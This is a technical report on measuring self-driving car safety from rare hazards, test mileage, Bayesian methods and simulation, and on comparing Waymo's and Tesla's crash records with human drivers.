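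*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the estimate to machine learning systems and extends it to situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. The extension is useful because a single example is rarely enough to train a detector. If developers need five encounters with a hazard to fix it, the first fleet is much worse off than the table suggests. After 100 million miles, 99.6 percent of its rare-hazard encounters still involve types it has met fewer than five times.

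Counting types is harder on a real road than in the example. The estimate will be high if engineers treat every layout of a closed lane as a separate type, because nearly all their types will have occurred once, and low if they put all closures into one type. The two collisions with the towed pickup would count as a repeat, although there was only one hazard. A hazard that both the car's software and the reviewers overlook doesn't enter the count.

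### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used a similar comparison to argue against relying on road tests. Suppose a car has an unsafe "surprise" every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every surprise they see. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they see only 1 percent of the kinds. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

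A distribution of this second sort has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds of events together make up a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures might never make it acceptably safe. Cars would also have to recognize unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously.

More simulation doesn't necessarily reveal hazards missing from the recordings it is based on. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 billion simulated miles based on the recordings. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 90 percent chance of being absent from the road tests and a 37 percent chance of being absent from the recordings. Each such hazard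 matters little, but a few hundred together could cause deaths far more often than human drivers do.

How much this matters depends on how heavy the tail is, and Koopman doesn't claim to know. He put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in the 2018 slides. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise. A car that learned to stop for any solid object would be protected against thousands of kinds of surprise at once. But a fix may not work even for the hazard it targets, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed.

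In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that nobody can catch every rare case and asks whether companies can catch enough to make the remaining risk tolerable. Koopman thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, robotaxis will depend on remote workers, who can help only if the car detects that it needs help. This is a serious weakness because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

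The heavy-tail argument shows that testing may not make a car safer, but it doesn't show that testing can't measure how safe the car is. In Koopman's second example, the billion test miles would contain about 1,000 unsafe surprises. Fixing them would hardly improve the car, but nobody looking at that record would think the car was safe.

### Limiting the total harm without a list of hazards

A regulator doesn't need to know the hazard types to put a limit on the total death rate. If each type causes deaths at its own constant rate, deaths from all types together occur at a constant rate equal to the sum, and the 3/n rule applies to that sum. A fleet with no deaths in 275 million miles has an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from all hazards, including those it has never encountered. The limit is the same whether there are 10,000 hazard types or a million.

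A heavy tail can give better evidence about how a car handles new hazards. In its first billion miles, the second fleet has about 95,000 encounters with a type of hazard that is new to it. If no one dies in any of them, the risk of death in such an encounter is at most 3/95,000, or about 0.003 percent. The fleet will keep meeting new hazards, but it would have a long record of handling them without a death. This reasoning assumes that future hazards are no harder than earlier ones, which may be false if the rarest hazards are also the strangest.

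This reply to the heavy-tail argument is sound only if conditions stay the same. The record sets a limit on unseen hazards only because the fleet could have met them, so it sets no limit on hazards that exist only in a city where the fleet has never driven.

Some hazards also depend on time more than on miles. Koopman mentions hurricanes, earthquakes and power cuts, which can confuse many cars at once. A fleet of 4,488 cars that drives 275 million miles in ten months has had only ten months in which an earthquake could occur. Adding cars raises the mileage without lengthening that period.

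The limit is also loose, because after 275 million miles without a death, unseen hazards could still cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers do. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and at that rate a fleet that drove all those miles would kill about 33,000 people a year.

Crash statistics for human drivers offer another way to put an upper bound on the risk from unlisted hazards. *The missing link* (2021) cites, as an example, a US government list of situations that lead to crashes, which covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. A developer who tests every situation on the list might then allow 0.6 percent for situations not on it. But this assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as people. Human drivers rarely have trouble seeing that a pickup is under tow, so a list based on their crashes could easily leave out that hazard.

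### Combining miles with earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles. One of Zhao's co-authors objected in the same mailing-list discussion that anyone developing a vehicle would take precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Bayesian methods can include this confidence in a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the crash rate before the test, and then update the prior with the results.

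Morton and colleagues use a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β as the prior. After k events in n miles, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n. If α starts at 1, the earlier evidence has the same effect as β miles without an event. A prior equivalent to 100 million event-free miles would therefore reduce the distance needed to show that a vehicle matches human drivers from 275 million to 175 million miles.

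The prior is hard to choose. Zhao and colleagues object that assessors can seldom justify a complete distribution, and its shape strongly affects the answer when few or no deaths have been recorded. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the lowest death rate that any car could achieve and how confident they are that the car has reached an engineering goal, such as being 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then uses whichever prior fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the car.

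If nobody has died, this worst case has two possibilities: the car exactly meets its goal, or it is very slightly worse than a human driver. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. A car that meets the goal has a 99 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the worse car has a 47 percent chance. The ratio is 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

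In the first case, most of the final confidence was there before the test. Someone who began with 95 percent confidence would not need to drive any test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from simulation or from simple backup systems that engineers can verify and that stop the car safely. A backup that stops for any obstacle might well protect against unknown hazards. Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because developers simulate hazards they already know about.

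A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. An assessor with 90 percent initial confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death to show a rate below 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, but 3.88 billion if one death occurs. In the worst case the method considers, a car that meets its goal is nearly perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much of a driving record carries over to a new city or software version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the developer then updates its software. If the update is certainly no worse than the old version, no further miles are needed. With 99 percent confidence that it is no worse, the new version needs 19 million miles without a death, and with 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million. Old miles therefore still count as evidence after an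 update, but even a small doubt about the new version means driving millions more.

The result also depends on how much detail the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. It shows that records that count failures without separating the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious.

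Bishop and colleagues propose "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet expands in stages. After 100 million miles without a death, the simple 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, so the next 10 million miles should cause at most 0.3 deaths on average. If those miles also pass without a death, the next stage can be slightly larger. This keeps the expected harm of each stage small while evidence accumulates, although an update or a move to a new city can weaken the earlier evidence.

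### Testing rare events more often than they occur

Developers can estimate the risk of a known hazard without waiting for it to occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains a method from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. The method multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability that the car fails when it occurs, and developers can measure the two separately.

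Suppose recorded driving shows, with 97.5 percent confidence, that an obstacle of some kind lies in the car's lane at most once every 10,000 miles. Engineers then stage 3,700 encounters on a test track, and the car stops every time. At the same confidence, its failure probability is at most 0.1 percent. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one failure per 10 million miles, with at least 95 percent confidence overall. Showing this through ordinary driving would take 30 million miles without a failure.

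Simulation extends the idea to combinations of events that are too numerous to stage. But simulating ordinary traffic is inefficient because few runs produce a dangerous event. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) that the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the event's probability. Estimating a one-in-a-million crash probability to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100 million runs.

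Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated probability for the change. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1 percent of those cases. The true probability of such a crash is one in a million per drive. If the simulator instead makes a pedestrian run into the road on half of all drives, 10,000 simulated drives will contain about 5,000 such events and 50 crashes.

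Each crash then gets a weight equal to the event's real probability divided by its simulated one, here 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, which is the correct value. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million runs to produce 50 crashes.

The weights are needed to estimate a failure rate for the road. In the example above, the unweighted crash rate would be 0.5 percent, 5,000 times too high. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, trained a simulated pedestrian to provoke failures and then reported the share of tests the car passed, without reweighting. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often the car would fail on the road.

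The saving is much smaller in real tests than in this example, because nobody knows in advance which of many variables to change. O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to search simulated highway traffic for dangerous conditions. It ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous ones, shifted the sampling towards similar conditions and repeated the process. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

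Importance sampling also can't correct an inaccurate model of the world. If pedestrians actually run out on one drive in 1,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, and extra runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states that existing models often fail to reproduce real collision rates, largely because they represent rare driver behaviour badly. It proposes a formula with one or two parameters that fits such behaviour better.

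A hazard that nobody modelled is a more basic problem, because its probability in the simulator is zero and no weight can correct for that. If the second fleet's developers modelled every hazard type the fleet met in a billion miles, the simulator would contain about 95,000 types, and the cars would still meet an unmodelled one every 11,000 miles.

The car's own behaviour can also create hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving program. If a new program occasionally makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, the simulator has no model of how they react. Repeating the same tests has a similar weakness, which Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call the "pesticide paradox". Debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find.

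### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as to count. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that most driving data contain almost no information about safety-critical events, which makes training inefficient. Each training example produces a small correction to the network's weights, and the program applies the average. Suppose one example in a million is critical and produces a useful correction of size 1, while the others produce corrections of +1 or −1 at random. The random corrections sum to zero on average, but the sum typically differs from zero by about 1,000, which is large enough to hide the useful correction.

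Liu and Feng prove that setting the corrections from ordinary examples to zero leaves the expected result unchanged and reduces its variance. If critical events make up a share ρ of the data, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million here. A program that used all the corrections would need a million times as many examples to be equally reliable. The proof assumes that corrections from ordinary examples are as large as those from critical ones. This is plausible early in training, but once a network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce only small corrections.

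The obvious remedy is to train only on critical events, but someone has to decide which events are critical. Liu and Feng point out that crashes aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

They distinguish this problem from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Testing every combination of ten variables with ten values each takes 10 billion tests. The two problems make each other worse. The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most tests that use it cover only short scenes with a few other road users. Deep learning works better with many variables, but it needs many examples of the critical events.

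## Crash records of driverless fleets and the safety arguments built on them

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over the same distance on comparable streets, human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury crashes. This comparison is the strongest form of the mileage argument, and it can be made without a list of hazards because the crash count already includes every hazard that the cars handled badly enough to injure someone. The record is decisive for injuries on city streets but not yet for deaths, and it shows little about how the cars handle any particular rare object.

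### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order on automated vehicles. The human benchmark combines police-reported crashes with official estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits the benchmark to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

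Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet with one crashed car per 100 miles is therefore no worse than these drivers, although it would look twice as bad if compared with their rate of one crash per 200 miles.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
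|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact. That rate is uncertain too, but Waymo would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes without the correction for unreported crashes.

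The reduction has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison of crash types, summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It reports that the first found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newest figures show the same pattern.

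| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

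Nearly half of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind, which a car can do little to prevent.

Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate of at most about one per 31 million miles, or 15 percent of the human rate. Hazards the fleet had not yet met can't have been adding more than that to the serious-crash rate, provided the cars could have met them on these roads with this software.

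### Checks by insurers and outside researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of driverless and human crash rates without estimating how many crashes people fail to report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (interval 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64.

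Fifty million miles were too few to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of the rarer types of crash than human drivers do. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 2.5, and the uncertainty interval runs from 62 percent fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo later reported nine such crashes where human drivers would have had 65. That difference is much clearer, but the comparison relies on the company's own benchmark.

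Insurance claims provide a different kind of check, because a liability claim is made against the party believed to be responsible. Waymo would not normally face one when another car hits its vehicle from behind. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. The study found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the lack of newer safety equipment in older cars explains little of the difference.

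### Whether the record is long enough for deaths

Waymo states that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. Its driverless total is almost exactly 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death just to show that it matches the human death rate.

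In the IIHS data for the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The chance of their being in at most one would be 1.7 percent, and the chance of at most two would be 6 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, Waymo's record would therefore be a significant improvement with one fatal crash but not with two.

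Six deaths may also be too many to expect on the streets Waymo uses. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the miles driven at each speed limit, but slower roads would mean fewer deaths whoever was driving.

The question may be answered soon. Waymo's total reached 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, up about 100 million in six months. At that pace it would pass a billion in under four years. Over a billion miles, human drivers would be in about 22 fatal crashes at the IIHS rate, and a fleet with 80 percent fewer would be in four or five. Confirming a difference that large takes far fewer miles than the 11 billion Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20 percent improvement.

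### Why rare failures hardly affect the average

A fleet can have this record and still fail to detect a certain kind of object every time it meets one. If a Waymo met such an object once every 10 million miles, and one encounter in ten caused an injury, the fleet would have had about 27 of these encounters, and they would account for about three of the 183 injury crashes. Chance alone moves the injury crash total by about 14 in either direction, so nobody could find the defect from the crash rate.

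The record does limit how many such objects there can be. Sixty-eight of them would produce all 183 injury crashes, and most of those crashes clearly had other causes, so there may be a few blind spots this dangerous, but not hundreds.

Common situations dominate the average in other fleets too. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who developed two driving tests in 2025, cite research in which over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as a reason not to concentrate testing on rare cases. It is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but a small share of crashes can still come from situations in which a car is very likely to fail.

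Many failures also end without an injury or a crash. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes and illegally passed school buses without any reported collisions, so the figures above don't include these failures. Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 incidents that they didn't consider crashes, some of which involved cars running over small road debris. A car that fails to detect a plank will often cause this kind of incident.

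Waymo has had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, where people would have had 72. This difference does not show that its cars are better at recognising unfamiliar objects. People often have such crashes because they are drunk, tired or driving too fast, and a computer can avoid nearly all of those without being any better than a person at recognising a fallen power line.

Remote staff and operating limits reduce exposure further. Waymo's cars can ask a person for help in uncommon situations, and the company says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The crash record therefore measures the whole service, including the remote workers and the choice of roads. That is the right measure for someone deciding whether to take a ride, but it doesn't show how well the perception system would do without help or in places the company avoids.

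Waymo answers doubts about its cars' safety by pointing out that they drive millions of miles a week. At this scale, events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car happen regularly, and a fleet that couldn't handle many of them would have a much higher crash rate. This argument is convincing for such events, but the crash rate isn't similar evidence that the fleet can handle hazards it has met once or never.

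### Miles as training data and miles as proof

Companies also cite mileage as a source of training examples. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe driving without supervision requires "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a very long tail (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Electrek reports that his earlier figure was 6 billion.

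The reasoning is sound up to a point. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles should turn up about 100 times in 10 billion miles, which may be enough to train a detector if the cars record it and the developers find the recordings. But the mileage needed depends on the distribution of rare hazards. The hypothetical fleet with 10,000 hazard types would probably have met them all after 1 billion miles. The fleet with a million types would not yet have met 37 percent of them after 10 billion miles and would still meet a new one every 27,000 miles.

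Miles driven can prove that a fleet is safe only if the software and roads stay much the same and nobody is there to take over from the car. When developers retrain the software to fix a failure, the next version should be safer, but the earlier miles are then evidence about a version the fleet no longer uses.

When a supervising driver takes over, the recording marks a probable mistake by the software, which is useful for training. But the intervention also hides what the car would have done alone, which makes the crash record weaker evidence that the software is safe. If software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000, the record shows one crash per 10 million miles. Without the driver, the same software could crash a thousand times as often.

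### Tesla's supervised and driverless miles

Nearly all of Tesla's miles are supervised. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes while a driver watches the road and remains responsible. Carscoops reported that the total passed 10.03 billion miles later in 2026, including 3.7 billion in cities, and was growing by about 29 million a day. Tesla had reached Musk's figure, but its customers still had to supervise their cars.

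Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference. Electrek notes that experts have long criticised Tesla's method. *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that US senators have asked for evidence of the tenfold claim. Even with a perfect benchmark, the comparison would describe a person and a computer driving together, so it could show that FSD helps an attentive driver but not that it is safe without one.

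Newer crash reports are also hard to interpret, because a system can be active in a crash without causing it and because redactions in the federal records make it difficult for outsiders to find out whether the car failed to detect something. In July 2026, companies' reports to NHTSA included a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further deadly crashes and the redactions.

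*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways grew from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. City streets have more crashes per mile, so part of the increase in crashes could come from the change in roads rather than from worse software.

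Tesla's driverless record is tiny by comparison. In July 2026 the company told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla's own figure for the average human driver is one major collision per 660,000 miles, which gives that driver a 56 percent chance of covering the same distance without one, so one would expect a clean record of this length even from a car no better than a person.

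Neither company's record thus provides a death rate for driverless cars. Tesla's ten billion miles are enough to measure a death rate, since human drivers would cause roughly 109 deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate, but those miles were supervised. Waymo's miles are driverless, but there are too few of them to measure a death rate.

### Objections to the Waymo comparison

Waymo combines all its software versions into one record. It argues that studies of emergency braking also group different products, and that recent miles count most because the fleet has grown so quickly. The trend in crashes is reassuring. An example on the company's safety page lists 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. If the counting rules have stayed the same, there were only 46 more in the next 200 million miles, compared with the 96 expected at the earlier rate.

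Waymo's crash record can't show that a single software release is safe. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet drives about 34 million miles in two months. A release with five times Waymo's usual rate of serious crashes would still have a 15 percent chance of causing none in that time. The August 2025 release that made cars drive past school buses would have been even harder to detect from crash counts, because the violations weren't crashes.

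Expansion to new places raises a similar doubt, although the results have carried over so far. In Atlanta, one of the newer cities, Waymo had seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 56. But there is no comparable record for snow or freeways, because none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow and all the figures exclude freeways. Weaver's *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in every market, and it had driven few freeway miles before then.

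Waymo's crash record also does not extend to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless fleets in San Francisco with people driving for ride-hailing services. Waymo, which had then driven about a million miles, crashed less often than these drivers, while Cruise crashed significantly more often.

Critics also object to the human benchmark, which Streetsblog (2026) calls far too low. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They consider it legitimate to compare a fleet with how people actually drive, but add that doing better than the benchmark doesn't make the fleet "safe". If careful, sober drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many miles such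 people drive.

The choice of area can matter more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS study puts the human rate at 1.28, partly because it covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and doesn't add unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below the first figure but 48 percent below the second. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo drives mostly in dense districts and reports even minor injuries. It is therefore much clearer that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate than exactly how much lower it is.

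Waymo reports its own mileage, and no federal rule requires it to. If the company had reported twice its true mileage, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 64 percent, so only a very large error could reverse the conclusion. Crash reports are compulsory, and NHTSA can investigate missing ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Its results agree with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, although this method can't show how often any fleet crashes.

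Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. But the empty cars can't explain the 93 percent reduction in injuries to pedestrians, or why airbags went off in Waymo's own cars 95 percent less often than in human-driven ones.

The hardest objection to answer concerns rare, severe events. The comparison classifies each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that killed ten people would count the same as one that killed one. The crash record is also weak evidence of how a fleet would perform in an earthquake or after a faulty update that affects hundreds of cars at once.

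### Safety cases and driving tests

Standards bodies and developers treat mileage as one kind of evidence among several. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a component failing, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system and testing it. They look for unknown ones through varied road driving and simulation, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An object that nobody has encountered belongs to the unknown group. Mileage helps estimate how many unknown hazards remain, since a fleet that keeps encountering new ones must have many left to find.

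UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. It doesn't require a set number of miles. A developer might claim that its car stops for any large solid object in its lane, and support this with track tests using objects absent from the training data. The standard also calls for monitoring after release. If a car hit a sofa without braking, the developer would have to revise the claim as well as add sofas to the training set. This approach deals with unseen objects better than a list of known objects does, but it depends on how well the test objects represent the ones the car will meet.

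Waymo also uses a safety case. Before each release, it checks the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations against acceptance criteria, and afterwards it uses the crash record to confirm that the process worked. One of its methods uses simulation to compare the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average motorist.

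Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such reconstructions contain only hazards that killed people in human-driven cars, so they can't include an object that confuses software but not people.

The two Michigan tests are designed so that outside assessors can run them without access to a car's software. In the Driver Licensing Test, Liu and colleagues use 14 scenarios that represent 71.5 percent of crashes in the urban setting they chose. For a car cutting in, they took 11,701 real examples and varied the gap and the difference in speed. They graded each case by how hard the tested car must brake, from a level that most drivers exceed to one that fewer than 1 percent exceed. The car drives each case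 three times, and it fails the whole test if it collides once in any scenario.

The Driving Intelligence Test puts a car in simulated city traffic and uses importance sampling to make dangerous encounters more frequent. It was used to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Corrected for this sampling, its crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware.Universe also failed at least six of the 14 licensing scenarios. The simulation exposed problems the researchers hadn't anticipated, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

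The licensing test covers neither unseen objects nor unseen situations, because its scenarios are fixed in advance. The traffic simulation can produce combinations of vehicles and people that nobody planned, so it can reveal unknown failures in how a car interacts with them. However many miles the car drives, though, the simulation can't produce a kind of object that nobody has modelled.
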